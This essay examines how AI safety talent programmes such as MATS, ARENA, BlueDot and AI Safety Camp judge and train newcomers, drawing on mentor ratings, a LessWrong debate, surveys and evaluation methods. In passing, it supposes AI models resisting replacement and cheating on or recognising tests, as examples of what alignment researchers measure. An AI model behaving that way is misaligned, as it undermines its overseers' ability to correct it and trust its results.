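Mentors give separate marks for domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and mission alignment, but the marks mostly rise and fall together. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of marks that accounts for the most variation between people. In each of four cohorts of 76 to 106 fellows, a combination that weighted all four marks about equally accounted for between 60% and 69% of the variation. Four unrelated marks would give about 25%, and four identical ones 100%. If every pair of marks were equally correlated, a share of 60% to 69% would correspond to a correlation of roughly 0.47 to 0.59.

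MATS attributes this to the halo effect, where an overall impression of a person affects how each quality is judged. The psychologist Edward Thorndike described it in 1920, after finding that army officers' ratings of their men's physique, intelligence, leadership and character agreed more closely than seemed plausible. But the ratings may also agree because good researchers are good at several things. Correlations between ratings aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, and MATS had no independent measure to compare the ratings with.

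Student Voice's *Halo effects and useful detail in teaching evaluations* (2026) describes how Edmund Cannon and Giam Pietro Cipriani used a survey question that asked Italian university students whether their lecture room was adequate, and checked the answers against the rooms' known sizes. They found a halo effect, in which students who liked a course also rated its room more favourably, but the answers still carried real information about the rooms. Mentors' marks are probably similar, and a low mark for knowledge of AI safety may partly reflect a mentor's general disappointment.

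If mentors' marks are subject to a halo effect, a mentor who praises one skill and criticises another is more credible than one who finds a fellow weak in everything, because the halo effect makes marks more alike. MATS's figures suggest that mentors do make such distinctions. In the table, a second combination of marks accounted for another 21 to 23% of the variation, at least about twice as much as the third, though the text of the analysis contradicts this by giving 10 to 15%. MATS has not published which skills this combination separates. It may separate technical ability from commitment, since coding scores were related to mission alignment and hardly at all to domain skill.

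Reviewers' grades of the research plans that fellows write during the programme provide a rough check on mentors' judgements. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* compares these grades with mentors' ratings of the same people and finds rank correlations of +0.23, +0.11 and +0.06 in three cohorts of 72 to 98 fellows. Close agreement was unlikely, because the reviewers read a document while the mentors watched someone work, and the grading scheme changed between cohorts. Even so, if asked which fellows lacked research taste, the two groups would probably have named rather different people.

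Mentors' ratings are also hard to predict from applications. Test scores, education, background and, where available, reviewers' scores explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in the three cohorts. These figures overstate how well applications predict ratings, because with 55 to 67 fellows and seven to nine features, random numbers would explain about 11 to 17%. The 8% in winter 2024-25 is about what chance would give. Probably applications contain little of what matters in research, mentors' ratings contain a good deal of noise, and luck affects whether a fellow gets a project that works.

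The EA Society, a student group at the London School of Economics, found a moderate link between application scores and what people later did on its reading fellowship. However, one of the outcomes it measured was the facilitators' opinion of how well each person contributed to discussions, so part of the study compared one judgement with another, a common weakness in this kind of research.

### What long observation catches

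The best argument for trusting mentors is that they see things no test measures. Over three months a mentor learns whether a fellow gets suspicious when a result looks too good, asks for help before losing a week, and gives up a bad idea without being told. In the late 2025 interviews, employers told MATS that having worked with someone, or hearing from a trusted colleague who had, was far more informative than credentials, job interviews or even publications. Similarly, most of the people yams and colleagues interviewed thought the reliable way to identify a good Connector was for several experts to talk with the person over some weeks, and only a few trusted coding tests or measures of general intelligence.

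Employers also admitted that three months is often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision, the distinction they most want to make. Some wanted longer fellowships for this reason. Others preferred four-week trials, which would let them see four or five times as many people but produce less research.

Short interviews are weaker evidence. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, estimated how strongly different hiring methods correlate with later job performance. The correlation was 0.42 for structured interviews, 0.33 for samples of real work, and 0.19 for unstructured interviews. In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same questions and interviewers score the answers to a common standard. They argued that earlier reviews had overcorrected for range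 restriction. The best known of those reviews, by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter in 1998, had put work samples at 0.54 and reference checks at 0.26. Most of the underlying studies measured job performance by supervisors' ratings, so these estimates also depend on the kind of judgement they might help to assess.

A hiring round close to the field shows that a short interview may do little to distinguish candidates. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) had 85 applicants for a software engineering post. Of the 48 people who took its screening interview, 45 passed, but only 8 of the 35 who took its trial task did. Traditional qualifications were almost unrelated to who got an offer. CEA counted offers, not later performance, so the trial task's low pass rate doesn't show that it picked the right people. But a manager who had only met the candidates at interview would have thought nearly all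 of them could do the job.

Employers told MATS that academic references are nearly useless, because "every professor says their students are brilliant", but that an assessment from a safety researcher whose standards they know counts for a lot. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* tests this on a small sample, the winter 2026 cohort. The 32 fellows with a referee from an AI safety organisation later received an average mentor rating of 7.65, compared with 7.31 for the 54 without one. The 40 with a referee from academic machine learning averaged 7.18, compared with 7.67 for the rest.

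These differences are small, and knowing about the safety referee added nothing once MATS accounted for its reviewers' scores. MATS also did not examine what the referees wrote, which is what the employers were talking about. A safety referee and a mentor may also know each other and share the same idea of a promising researcher. Their agreement would then come partly from belonging to the same small community, and an engineer from outside it would start at a disadvantage unrelated to skill.

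### What each kind of claim is worth

A specific account from someone who worked with a newcomer for months deserves a good deal of trust. Claims should carry less weight the further they go beyond the speaker's direct experience, however senior the speaker is.

| Claim | Example | What the speaker has usually seen | Main distortions | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation of a person | "He couldn't debug the training run without help" | Months of one person's work | Overall impression colours each mark; the mentor chose the fellow | High for a specific incident, and higher if another observer agrees; low for small differences between ratings |
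| Hiring preference | "We would hire an experienced engineer next" | The team's own backlog and vacancies | Reflects present needs; may change within a year or two | High for that team now; low as a guide to what a student should learn |
| Diagnosis of the field | "AI safety is short of people who can build" | The speaker's own applicants and colleagues' talk | Screened applicants, merged answers, the same few authors | Moderate if independent organisations report the same lack and give numbers; otherwise low |
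| Explanation of the cause | "Reading groups produce people who can't code" | Rarely a fair comparison between routes | Trade-offs created by admission; differences in age | Very low, but useful as a hypothesis to test |

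## Which gap is easier to close later?

Few newcomers arrive with everything a team wants, so programmes and employers have to decide which weakness to accept. If people can learn the arguments about AI risk in a few weeks on the job, it makes sense to admit strong engineers who have never thought about the subject. If engineering is quicker to learn, it makes sense to admit people who know the arguments but are weaker engineers. In November 2025 several people who know the field well argued about this on the forum LessWrong.

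### The argument about MATS fellows

The argument over which gap is easier to close later began in the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders*, a post in which Ryan Kidd of MATS argued that the field should give more status to people who start and grow organisations. He wrote that applications from would-be fellows were growing 1.8-fold a year, while the supply of working researchers grew only 1.25-fold. He admitted that he had a conflict of interest, as a founder himself, and less evidence than he would like. He also dismissed the worry that fast growth would dilute the field, arguing that programmes such as ARENA and MATS could keep their standards high however many weak candidates applied.

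Oliver Habryka of LessWrong replied that they couldn't. He argued that many of the people a programme turns away stay around, think they deserve a share of the field's resources, and put pressure on every method the field uses to judge talent. He compared this to the pressure on elite universities to lower admission standards and inflate grades. Kidd answered that the bar at MATS had risen with every programme for four years, which astonished Habryka. He thought it obvious that the median fellow had got worse over the last few cohorts, and that by the end of a programme half the fellows "couldn't really tell you why AI might be an existential risk at all". He allowed that they might be better machine-learning researchers, but considered them worse contributors to the field.

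Kidd said that, in his personal experience, the claim about half the fellows was incorrect. He pointed to the falling acceptance rate and said that mentors' ratings, job placements and coding scores had consistently risen. But he agreed that the average fellow probably spent far more time on experiments, relative to reading about strategy, than three years earlier. The share of strong Connectors among fellows also seemed to him to have fallen, though he thought their number had generally grown. He believed the cause was a shift from theoretical to empirical mentors, more and more of whom cared mainly about how well a fellow carried out research. Kidd saw this as "a feature, not a bug". He said even the technical mentors Habryka admired mostly looked for research ability and thought people could learn strategy and research taste on the job.

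This argument is strong if the job is to help a senior researcher with a backlog. A fellow who can't run experiments is of little use to that team from the first day, while one with no strategic views can rely on the mentor's for a while.

Habryka agreed that people can often learn strategy and taste on the job, but he doubted that mentors could always teach these skills, because most of the MATS mentors who did good research didn't necessarily know what mattered most for the field. He worried more about motive, and felt "very doomy" about recruiting people who didn't seem to care deeply about existential risk. Fellows with no commitment of their own will tend to drift towards the companies that want machine-learning researchers, because those companies have the most money and prestige to offer. He holds the same companies mainly responsible for the danger.

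Another commenter had seen this happen. Between 2018 and 2020 they had helped MIRI, one of the oldest alignment institutes, recruit at workshops. The participant they most clearly influenced was uninterested in AI safety at first and then decided to work on it, but a few months later left a job outside machine learning to work on making models more capable at OpenAI. Kidd estimated that only about 2% of MATS alumni did such work at leading AI companies. A further 22% did safety work at for-profit companies, and whether that counts as success depends on one's view of the companies.

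Richard Ngo, an independent researcher who, according to the podcast Manifold, used to work on OpenAI's governance team, wanted technical researchers who wished to understand very deeply how intelligence works. He was not convinced that caring about existential risk was the key quality, and thought it was only sometimes a good proxy for this wish. Most of the projects at the latest MATS poster showcase struck him as shallow. He contrasted them with his 2017 internship with the researcher Owain Evans, when he sat around thinking about AI safety for three months and wrote some blog posts. He believed this had helped him think more deeply afterwards, though he found it hard to say how much.

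Ngo also noticed that fellows have a reason to avoid such work, because a finished project does more for their careers even if a mentor wants careful thought. He had therefore chosen his latest fellows partly for being happy to think for the whole programme without pressure to produce anything. One reader who was new to AI and had no technical skills had found it incredibly difficult to get a mentor who allowed this, because most seemed to want help testing a specific hypothesis.

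Ngo's view has the advantage that curiosity can keep a researcher going after a mentor's plan runs out. But building more powerful systems is also a good way to satisfy curiosity about intelligence, so his test doesn't address Habryka's worry about where people end up. Habryka still warmed to it, explaining that he had mostly been thinking of people he would hire at his own organisation, Lightcone, and felt much less strongly about the field as a whole.

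Simon Lermen, a fellow in both summer 2023 and summer 2025, guessed that quality had gone down slightly. Fewer people greatly impressed him in 2025, but the 2023 cohort also had more very incompetent people. He called Habryka's claim "sadly somewhat true", since some fellows he talked to in 2025 seemed never to have really thought about existential risk, but he believed that most were very concerned about it. In a poll he ran, a significant minority had apparently pre-ordered the new book by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI risk.

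Lermen's account is probably the best testimony in the thread, because he saw both cohorts and was not defending a programme. It also suggests how Habryka and Kidd could each be partly right. If the weakest fellows have improved while the most striking ones have become rarer, the average may have barely changed. Whether that is progress depends on how much of the field's best work comes from a few exceptional people.

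Another reader suggested that the change came about because the early cohorts drew on people who had been interested in AI safety for years and wanted something like a summer internship. Most of those people have now been through the programme, the reader argued, so larger cohorts inevitably contain a smaller share of people like them. If so, fellows may arrive with less risk context even if MATS has never lowered its standards for it.

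### What the ratings show

MATS has since compiled figures on one of Kidd's measures. *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*, one of its unsigned analyses from May 2026, averages the four marks, each out of ten, that mentors gave every fellow.

| Cohort | Fellows rated | Mean | Median | Share rated 8 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 (cohort 6) | 95 | 7.20 | 7.25 | 22% |
| Winter 2024-25 (cohort 7) | 76 | 7.34 | 7.38 | 33% |
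| Summer 2025 (cohort 8) | 106 | 7.16 | 7.25 | 25% |
| Winter 2026 (cohort 9) | 93 | 7.52 | 7.50 | 40% |

When Kidd wrote that ratings had consistently risen, the three latest averages were 7.20, 7.34 and 7.16. They show neither that rise nor the decline Habryka described. The winter 2026 cohort had the highest average, but both winter cohorts scored higher than both summer ones, so comparing the first row with the last may mistake a seasonal difference for a trend. The average barely changed between the two summers and rose by 0.18 between the two winters.

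We can't conclude much from the flat averages, partly because they leave out the early cohorts that Habryka preferred, including the one in which Lermen first took part. Mentors also have no fixed standard. One who gets stronger applicants every year will probably expect more of them, and may keep giving sevens to better and better people. The mentors themselves also changed. Habryka suspected that ratings had gone up because more mentors wanted only machine-learning skill, and wondered whether MATS had plots of each mentor's ratings over time. MATS doesn't seem to have published any.

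Averaging the four marks can also hide changes in fellows' skills. If the average mark for knowledge of AI safety fell by a point while the mark for research execution rose by a point, the overall average would stay the same, even though fellows had changed in just the way Habryka and Kidd both describe. MATS could check for this by publishing the four averages separately for each cohort. These averages would still be imperfect, since a mentor's overall impression of a fellow seems to colour all four marks.

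Kidd's other measures are no more conclusive. Habryka pointed out that he would expect the acceptance rate to fall if more people were trying to game the process. Coding scores have barely correlated with mentors' ratings of the same people. The placement figures come from a late-2025 survey of MATS alumni, in which 83% to 100% of respondents from each cohort since summer 2023 worked in AI safety. Rates that high leave little room to show improvement. They are also based on 4 to 20 people per cohort, and successful alumni were more likely to reply.

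None of this directly shows whether fellows can explain why AI might be dangerous. Lermen suggested testing this by asking applicants basic questions, such as why a system trained by reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) might develop a drive for power, and having them answer without internet access. He proposed the test for admissions, but MATS could just as well give it to 30 randomly chosen fellows on the last day. If Habryka is right, about 15 of them would fail, and only two or three failures would be enough to refute him.

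### Knowing, caring and choosing

Habryka and Kidd were partly talking about different things. A fellow testing whether a model cheats on programming tasks could know the arguments about AI risk, care about them, or use them to choose research. If she knows them, she can explain why cheating today might be a warning about more capable systems. If she cares about them, she may turn down a better-paid job on a product team. If she can use them to choose research, she will notice that the model might behave well because it recognises the test, and she will redesign the experiment or drop it.

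Habryka's remark about half the fellows was about whether they knew the arguments (risk context), but his deeper fear was about whether they cared (mission alignment). Kidd's claim that people could learn strategy on the job was about choosing research, which is a large part of research taste, and a fellow who cares a great deal may still choose experiments badly.

Time spent in the AI safety community is a poor guide to any of these gaps. For summer 2026, MATS checked how well several application answers predicted whether at least one group of mentors would shortlist the applicant. On the AUC scale, where 0.5 is chance, the number of kinds of AI safety activity applicants listed scored 0.53, and their years of involvement scored 0.60. How closely their ranking of AI risks matched MATS's own scored 0.65, which is still modest. MATS's explanation is that the form doesn't distinguish a person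 with one substantial experience from a person with three superficial ones.

MATS seems to have moved somewhat towards Habryka's position since the dispute. When planning its autumn 2026 cohort, it treated mission alignment as a separate piece of work, and Chris Ackerman urged it in an internal memo to filter fellows more aggressively for mission alignment.

### What each gap costs to close

The quickest gap to close is not knowing the arguments. BlueDot's introductory course takes 25 to 30 hours. By contrast, yams and colleagues thought an outside Iterator might need six months of retraining, or roughly 1,000 hours of full-time work, which is more than thirty times as long.

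That comparison underestimates the time needed to close both gaps. For the outreach route the error is small, but 30 hours is only enough for a first acquaintance with the arguments. For the community route, the six months apply to people who have already proved themselves as engineers or scientists, and a student who has only been to a reading group starts much further back.

| What is missing | What might supply it | Rough cost | Basis for the estimate |
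|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing the arguments | A reading course | 25 to 30 hours | Length of BlueDot's course, not a test of what people remember |
| Experimental skill, in a proven engineer or scientist | Retraining in machine learning | Six months or more | Interviews by yams and colleagues |
| Technical skill, in a good first-year student | A degree and research projects | At least two years | Estimate by Georgia Tech's student organisers |
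| Skill with production code | Work as a software engineer | Years | Interviews by MATS |
| Using the arguments to choose research | Long conversations with experienced researchers | Unknown, probably years | Interviews by yams and colleagues |
| Caring about the risk | No method with good evidence | Unknown | Courses that mostly attracted people who already cared |

An engineer can learn PyTorch alone with a laptop, mostly using their own time. Research judgement develops through long conversations with professionals, who have little time to spare and mostly work in offices that outsiders can't enter. Learners also produce little while they are developing it. For this reason, yams and colleagues concluded that a fellowship should serve these learners as a residency rather than a bootcamp, and should not put too much weight on their early output.

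Kidd made a similar point in an undated comment explaining why MATS tries to speed up people already on their way into the field rather than convert outsiders. He wrote that producing a researcher takes a long time, that many people drop out, and that the rest often need an apprenticeship with one of a small number of mentors, who pass on knowledge that is hard to write down. Learning on the job is therefore harder to provide than it sounds, because it takes up the time of senior researchers, the people the field is shortest of.

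Still, learning on the job sometimes works. The 2024 report on talent needs describes Iterators who develop good research taste by running many experiments while following the wider debate about safety, and gives Ethan Perez, a well-known experimental researcher, as a possible example. It adds that some Iterators never come to lead a team. Its interviewees repeatedly said that for Connectors, study and experiments were not enough without regular argument with other people. Kidd's view therefore seems right for fellows who join such arguments but doubtful for those who only run experiments.

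Many fellows don't take part in readings and discussions unless they have to, and then they resent it. When MATS required its third cohort to read an introductory safety curriculum and attend discussions, the fellows valued this less than later cohorts valued a similar optional reading list. Attendance at optional events fell as each programme went on and fellows spent more time on research. Kidd said in 2025 that workshops and reading groups on strategy had generally drawn little interest, and he asked Habryka for better ideas. A commenter attributed this to fellows competing for extension funding. Kidd agreed in part, but noted that 75% of the previous cohort had been accepted for an extension.

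MATS reports that its summer 2023 fellows rated their gains in developing a theory of change at 5.9 out of 10, where 10 meant "substantially developed". They rated their gains in technical skill at 7.2, where 10 meant a significant improvement over what they would otherwise have done that summer. The two scales differ and people are poor judges of their own progress, so the gap is only a hint. But theory of change got the lower rating even though the fellows had to submit a research plan that explained its purpose, which calls for that skill.

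How fast the field grows also matters. A reader of *AI safety undervalues founders* argued that if a field grows slowly enough, newcomers have time to absorb its knowledge and strategic views before they pass them on to the next arrivals. The field expects more than 2,000 fellowship graduates in a single year, so many newcomers will learn from people who arrived only shortly before them. This is less of a problem for coding, since beginners can learn from a program that doesn't run even when no expert is available.

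Concern about the risk may be the hardest thing to instil later. Courses seem to create this motivation in only a minority of participants, judging by BlueDot's 2022 figures and the student group at the University of British Columbia. A programme can teach a brilliant but indifferent engineer the arguments in a month, but it has no good reason to expect the engineer to start caring. If it wants motivated people, it should probably look for motivation at admission.

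### What coding agents change

AI agents that write and run code are making one of these gaps much easier to work around. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's measurements of AI models' time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 it had reached up to 27 hours for the best public models on tasks with checkable answers, and it was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace it grows about tenfold in a year and more than triples in the six months that an outside engineer might spend on retraining.

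Twenty-seven hours is more than three working days, and much of what a new fellow does in the first weeks takes less time than that. One example is writing a script that runs one evaluation on six models and plots the results. A member of a reading group who could not have written that script in 2023 can now ask an agent for it. The models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks, so the script may well be better than one a junior engineer would have written.

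Agents are much less help in choosing what to test. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which retells a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of METR's tests of judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. Designing useful evaluations is a routine part of alignment research and a good example of what employers mean by research taste. One likely reason for the difference is that developers can train models by reinforcement learning wherever a computer can check the answer, and no computer can check whether a research question was worth asking. But this human advantage may not last, because Kinniment and colleagues also found models improving on tasks that are hard to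 score.

This fits the forecast employers gave MATS in late 2025. They expected fewer junior technical jobs within two to five years, and more demand for research taste, strategic judgement, people skills and the ability to direct AI systems. Judging by METR's figures from a year later, two years looks more realistic than five. Even Kidd, who defended mentors' preference in the dispute, thought they might start to value knowledge of strategy again as AI replaced or supplemented Iterators.

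There is a serious counterargument. The same employers found that senior engineers, who are better at spotting badly designed code, got far more out of AI tools than juniors did. If that is generally true, agents make engineering skill more valuable, at least the kind that takes years to acquire. In research, the danger is a wrong result that looks right. Suppose an agent builds a test of whether models resist replacement, and a bug makes it count every unreadable answer as cooperation. The results will then show almost no resistance. Someone who can't read the code may publish them, while an experienced engineer would probably check a sample of the raw answers first.

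The argument is probably weaker for research than for products. Employers mostly complained about code that someone would have to maintain, whereas a script for one experiment may last a week. The interviews are also a year old, and agents have improved a lot since. A newcomer from a reading group may need to learn how to check results thoroughly, which takes much less time than learning to design large systems. No one seems to have compared how well such newcomers and trained engineers do alignment research with the same agent.

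Agents could also make the engineering gap harder to close for those who still need to. Senior engineers learned to recognise bad design partly by writing and repairing a lot of code as juniors. If agents do that work and employers hire fewer juniors, newcomers will have fewer chances to develop the judgement that employers say they want.

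## Do bootcamps and fellowships work on the right gaps?

If junior researchers get fewer chances to learn on the job, training programmes will have to provide more of what they lack. BlueDot's entry course, the Saturday course TARA, the bootcamp ARENA and the fellowship MATS together cover most of the way from first interest to supervised research. The table compares them on the skills that mentors and employers say newcomers lack. "Requires" means that applicants need the skill to get in, and "teaches" means that the programme spends substantial time on it. The entries are rough judgements based on what each programme publishes.

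| Programme | Risk context | Coding and machine-learning tools | Production code | Research taste | Supervising others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot's entry course | Teaches | No | No | No | No |
| TARA | Hardly | Teaches | Only through some projects | A little, in a three-week project | No |
| ARENA | Requires some, adds a little | Requires Python, teaches machine learning | No | A little, in a one-week project | No |
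| MATS | Requires some, offers optional sessions | Mostly requires | Hardly | Tests for it, and teaches it through a mentor | No |

The courses concentrate on the basics of AI risk and machine learning, which beginners can learn from readings and exercises. None of the four programmes teaches people to supervise researchers, although employers in late 2025 named supervisors as their main shortage. *AI Safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised* argues more broadly that most programmes select and produce researchers, which leaves fewer people for advocacy and for running organisations. The writer had the impression from conversations that leaders of AI safety organisations broadly agreed, but that very few people were thinking about the problem, often independently of each other. MATS gives about 100 mentors practice at supervising, which may do more for the shortage of supervisors than anything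 it teaches the fellows.

### What ARENA's ratings show

ARENA publishes some of the most detailed figures on teaching. In summer 2026, it surveyed all 26 participants before the first day and again on the last day. They rated their own skill from 1 to 10 and guessed how long they would have needed to learn the material equally well on their own.

| Subject (one week each) | Own rating before | Own rating after | Estimated weeks of self-study |
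|---|---|---|---|
| Neural-network basics (optional) | 5.7 | 8.0 | 2.6 |
| Interpretability | 3.7 | 6.4 | 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.0 | 6.0 | 3.3 |
| Evaluations | 3.7 | 7.3 | 1.3 |

Confidence in particular tasks rose even more. Participants' average confidence that they could build an agent with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, went from 2.9 to 7.6. Participants also estimated that the material would have taken them 9.6 weeks of self-study, which ARENA compares with the five weeks of its course. But that estimate covers only the four taught weeks, since participants spent the fifth on projects, so the speed-up they reported is closer to 2.4 times than two.

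A month of full-time study almost certainly taught these participants something, and their ratings suggest it taught them a lot. But ARENA reports no test of skill at the end, so the ratings can't establish how much they could actually do. People who have just enjoyed a course tend to rate both it and themselves generously, and a beginner's 3 may not mean the same as the 3 of someone who now knows the subject. The evaluations week gives another reason for caution, because it produced the largest rise in general confidence even though participants thought they could have learned most of that week's material alone, and some complained that the exercises gave them little sense of whether their work was on track.

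ARENA could measure participants' progress better with little extra work, since it already writes a coding test for applicants. It could give participants an unfamiliar exercise on the first day, on the last day and three months later. The third result would matter most, because employers meet participants months after the course.

Speed may also be the wrong thing to measure, since some people might never have finished the material alone. One participant thought ARENA's main benefit was that it "provided the structure and motivation for it to actually happen". TARA's first participants, who took a shortened version of the same curriculum in 2025, put their chance of finishing the material alone at 41.8% on average, and 9 of the 19 who answered put it at 30% or lower. These are guesses by people who had just finished, but they seem plausible given how often people abandon online courses.

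Self-study may be getting easier, though. Participants estimated that learning the interpretability week's material on their own would have taken 3.5 weeks in the September 2025 course, 3.2 in January 2026 and 2.4 in the summer. ARENA doesn't explain the drop, and it changed the material between courses. One likely reason is that AI models have become good tutors. If so, the case for bootcamps will increasingly depend on what they offer beyond the exercises.

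ARENA participants work in a shared London office with researchers from other programmes, and many said they learned most about the wider field over lunch and dinner. They also heard at least two visiting speakers a week from the second week onwards. Engineers and physicists on the course probably pick up most of their context on AI risk from these conversations and talks, apart from some teaching on threat models in the evaluations week. The course gives less attention to research taste. Some participants wanted clearer guidance on what separates a strong evaluation from a weak one, including how to choose baselines, and several asked for more time on projects.

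When the course ended, six participants had full-time jobs in AI safety starting within four months. All six had received or accepted their offers before the course began, so these jobs can't be counted as placements by the course. Another six participants were in hiring processes, two of which had come about through ARENA or its office. ARENA calls these two "counterfactual placements", but neither person had a job yet. Of the rest, eight were applying, five planned to apply and one did not.

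### What MATS adds to people who are nearly ready

MATS doesn't try to close large gaps. In 2024 yams and colleagues wrote that it was more reliable to select applicants "90 percent of the way there" than to train even a very fast learner from scratch. Experimental researchers at that stage mainly needed a problem to work on and a community to support them.

The organizers also thought that research and networking were by far the best uses of a fellow's time, and planned to offer fewer optional events. The summer 2023 cohort had far more seminars than the next one, but rated them lower and attended less. The strategy sessions, which address risk context most directly, have had the same trouble. A fellow who arrives with only a vague idea of why the work matters could therefore leave understanding little more about it, apart from what they learned by writing a research plan.

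MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025, and 123 replied. They reported what they credited for the programme's effect on their careers.

| What alumni credited | Mentions |
|---|---|
| More research or technical skill | 32 |
| A stronger résumé | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| A mentor's reference | 21 |
| One-to-one support from MATS staff | 13 |
| Other | 6 |

In its written takeaways, MATS puts connections and the résumé first and says alumni named skills less often, which contradicts its own table. The takeaway makes more sense if one groups the résumé and the reference, which both help employers recognise a good candidate. Together they got 51 mentions, against 32 for skill. Alumni could apparently give more than one answer, so the 51 mentions may come from far fewer than 51 people. These answers come from the same survey as the placement figures, so successful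 alumni are probably overrepresented here too.

An older survey of alumni from the first four MATS programmes had similar results. In 2024, 72 alumni replied, a response rate of 46%. When asked how MATS had helped them in hiring rounds, 49% mentioned research or technical skills and 38% mentioned a record that employers could recognise. Among respondents, 82% called their peers the most valuable part of the programme or a significant one, and 72% said the same of their mentors.

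Two alumni thought they might have gained more engineering skill without the fellowship. One had left a job as a machine-learning engineer and believed they would plausibly have improved more as an engineer by staying, because the technical problems there were harder. The other would have spent the time learning to code. Two comments are weak evidence, but the effect is plausible because running quick experiments for a few months gives little practice at maintaining a large system. An engineer from industry can learn research through a fellowship, but will probably improve more slowly as an engineer while it lasts.

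### Can a screen close a gap?

A graduate of a good programme may get a job because the programme taught them something, because it admitted only people who were already good, or because employers trusted its name and its mentors' recommendations. Placement figures can't separate these explanations, so they can't show whether a programme closes skill gaps.

Suppose one in 20 applicants on the open market can do research without close supervision, compared with one in four graduates of a certain fellowship. To find one such person, an employer would have to assess about 20 people from the open market but only about four from the fellowship. Even if the fellowship taught its graduates nothing, the employer would save time and get a recruit with the skill it wanted, but the field would have no more independent researchers than before. If every employer recruited from the same fellowship, they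 would compete for the same people.

Vouching can help more when employers would otherwise have overlooked the person. A physicist with no publications in AI safety may already be able to do the work, but an employer can't tell. A reference from a known mentor who has worked with the physicist for three months supplies that information. Many people who come through outreach are probably in this position, since they have skills but no record or contacts in the field. Vouching does much less for a student who can't yet code.

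Screening also has limits that better tests won't remove. MATS warns that changing the selection process alone is unlikely to improve quality dramatically, because the applicant pool matters more than the scoring. This isn't conclusive, since it comes from an unsigned analysis that relies on mentors' ratings, which barely changed between cohorts. Still, if few people with both engineering skill and risk context apply, a programme can't admit many of them, and where it advertises may matter more than how it scores applications.

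### The missing comparison group

Knowing whether a programme teaches requires estimating its counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened to participants and what would have happened without the programme. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety and has no stake in the programmes, looked for such estimates. She audited 17 programmes, including MATS, ARENA, SPAR, BlueDot Impact and the Anthropic Fellows, using AI to find claims and then checking each figure against the live page.

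| What the programme published | Programmes, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A comparison group or follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
| Measures of success chosen before a cohort ran | 0 |
| The full cost of each outcome | 1 |
| The response rate of the survey behind its claims | 2 |
| Caveats beside its headline figure | 2 |

Thomas-Walters estimates that funders have put at least $70 million into such programmes. She found the strongest figures in recruitment posts and appeals for donations. LASR Labs, a research fellowship, tells recruits that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security, but it has published no impact report. BlueDot says that 25% of its graduates get impactful roles within six months, but it doesn't define an impactful role or give the number of graduates.

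She counts MATS among the more open programmes but is sceptical of its evidence too. In the 2024 survey, 78% of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, which combines two very different answers. She was most struck that 30% would have taken part without a stipend. She argues that people this keen are the most likely to have entered alignment research anyway, so MATS may be crediting its programme with results that come from whom it selects.

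This is a good reason to want a comparison group, but the 30% proves less than she suggests. Willingness to attend unpaid shows motivation, and motivated people can still gain a lot from teaching. They may value the mentor because they couldn't find one elsewhere, and without one a keen student might spend a year on a bad project.

Only one of the 17 programmes had commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. That programme, AI Safety Camp, puts beginners into project teams with a research mentor for some weeks. For its *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* (2024), Arb Research followed the careers of 101 people from three online camps. Not counting the camp project and work that grew out of it, 21 of them had published on AI only after the camp. After excluding people with earlier research experience in AI or a related field, Arb Research was left with eight who had plausibly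 changed direction because of the camp.

That is about 8%, and Arb Research settled on a range of 5% to 10%. With about 100 participants a year and a budget of $60,000 to $300,000, each additional researcher would cost between $6,000 and $60,000. The assessors put the cost of funding one person's year of retraining through grants at $53,000, which is close to the upper end. By that standard the camp looks cheap, if the eight would not have entered the field otherwise.

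That is uncertain, because the assessors judged it from each person's career history and had no comparison group either. They warned that the camp attracts people already interested in AI safety. Their survey was weaker evidence still, with 24 replies from about 249 participants. Four respondents called the camp pivotal, which is 1.6% of all participants if it was pivotal for nobody who didn't reply. The study did not assess the quality of the researchers' later work.

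### Comparing people on either side of the line

Thomas-Walters proposes a regression discontinuity study using records the programmes already have. If a programme scores its applicants and admits those above a cutoff, people just above the cutoff are almost the same as people just below it, but only those above it took part. A sudden jump in later success at the cutoff is therefore probably due to the programme.

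In this invented example, a programme admits everyone who scores 70 or more out of 100, and someone looks up where applicants work eighteen months later.

| Application score | Admitted? | Working full-time in AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| 61–63 | No | 35% |
| 64–66 | No | 40% |
| 67–69 | No | 45% |
| 70–72 | Yes | 60% |
| 73–75 | Yes | 65% |

1. The programme could truthfully say that 60% of its participants with scores of 70 to 72 went on to work in AI safety.
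2. In the band just below, 45% did so without the programme, so the raw difference is 15 percentage points.
3. Among rejected applicants, the share already rose by 5 points from each band to the next. About 50% of those scoring 70 to 72 would therefore have got there anyway.
4. The programme's effect near the line is about 10 points, a sixth of the 60% that might appear on its website.

The difficulty is finding enough applicants near the line. With 40 applicants in each of the two bands nearest it, the raw difference of 15 points would have a margin of error of about 22 points. A study would need nearly 400 people on each side to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points, and more once it allowed for the slope. MATS made about 120 offers for summer 2026, and only some of those applicants were close calls. Thomas-Walters therefore suggests pooling several programmes,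 or simply comparing those admitted with those who narrowly missed out.

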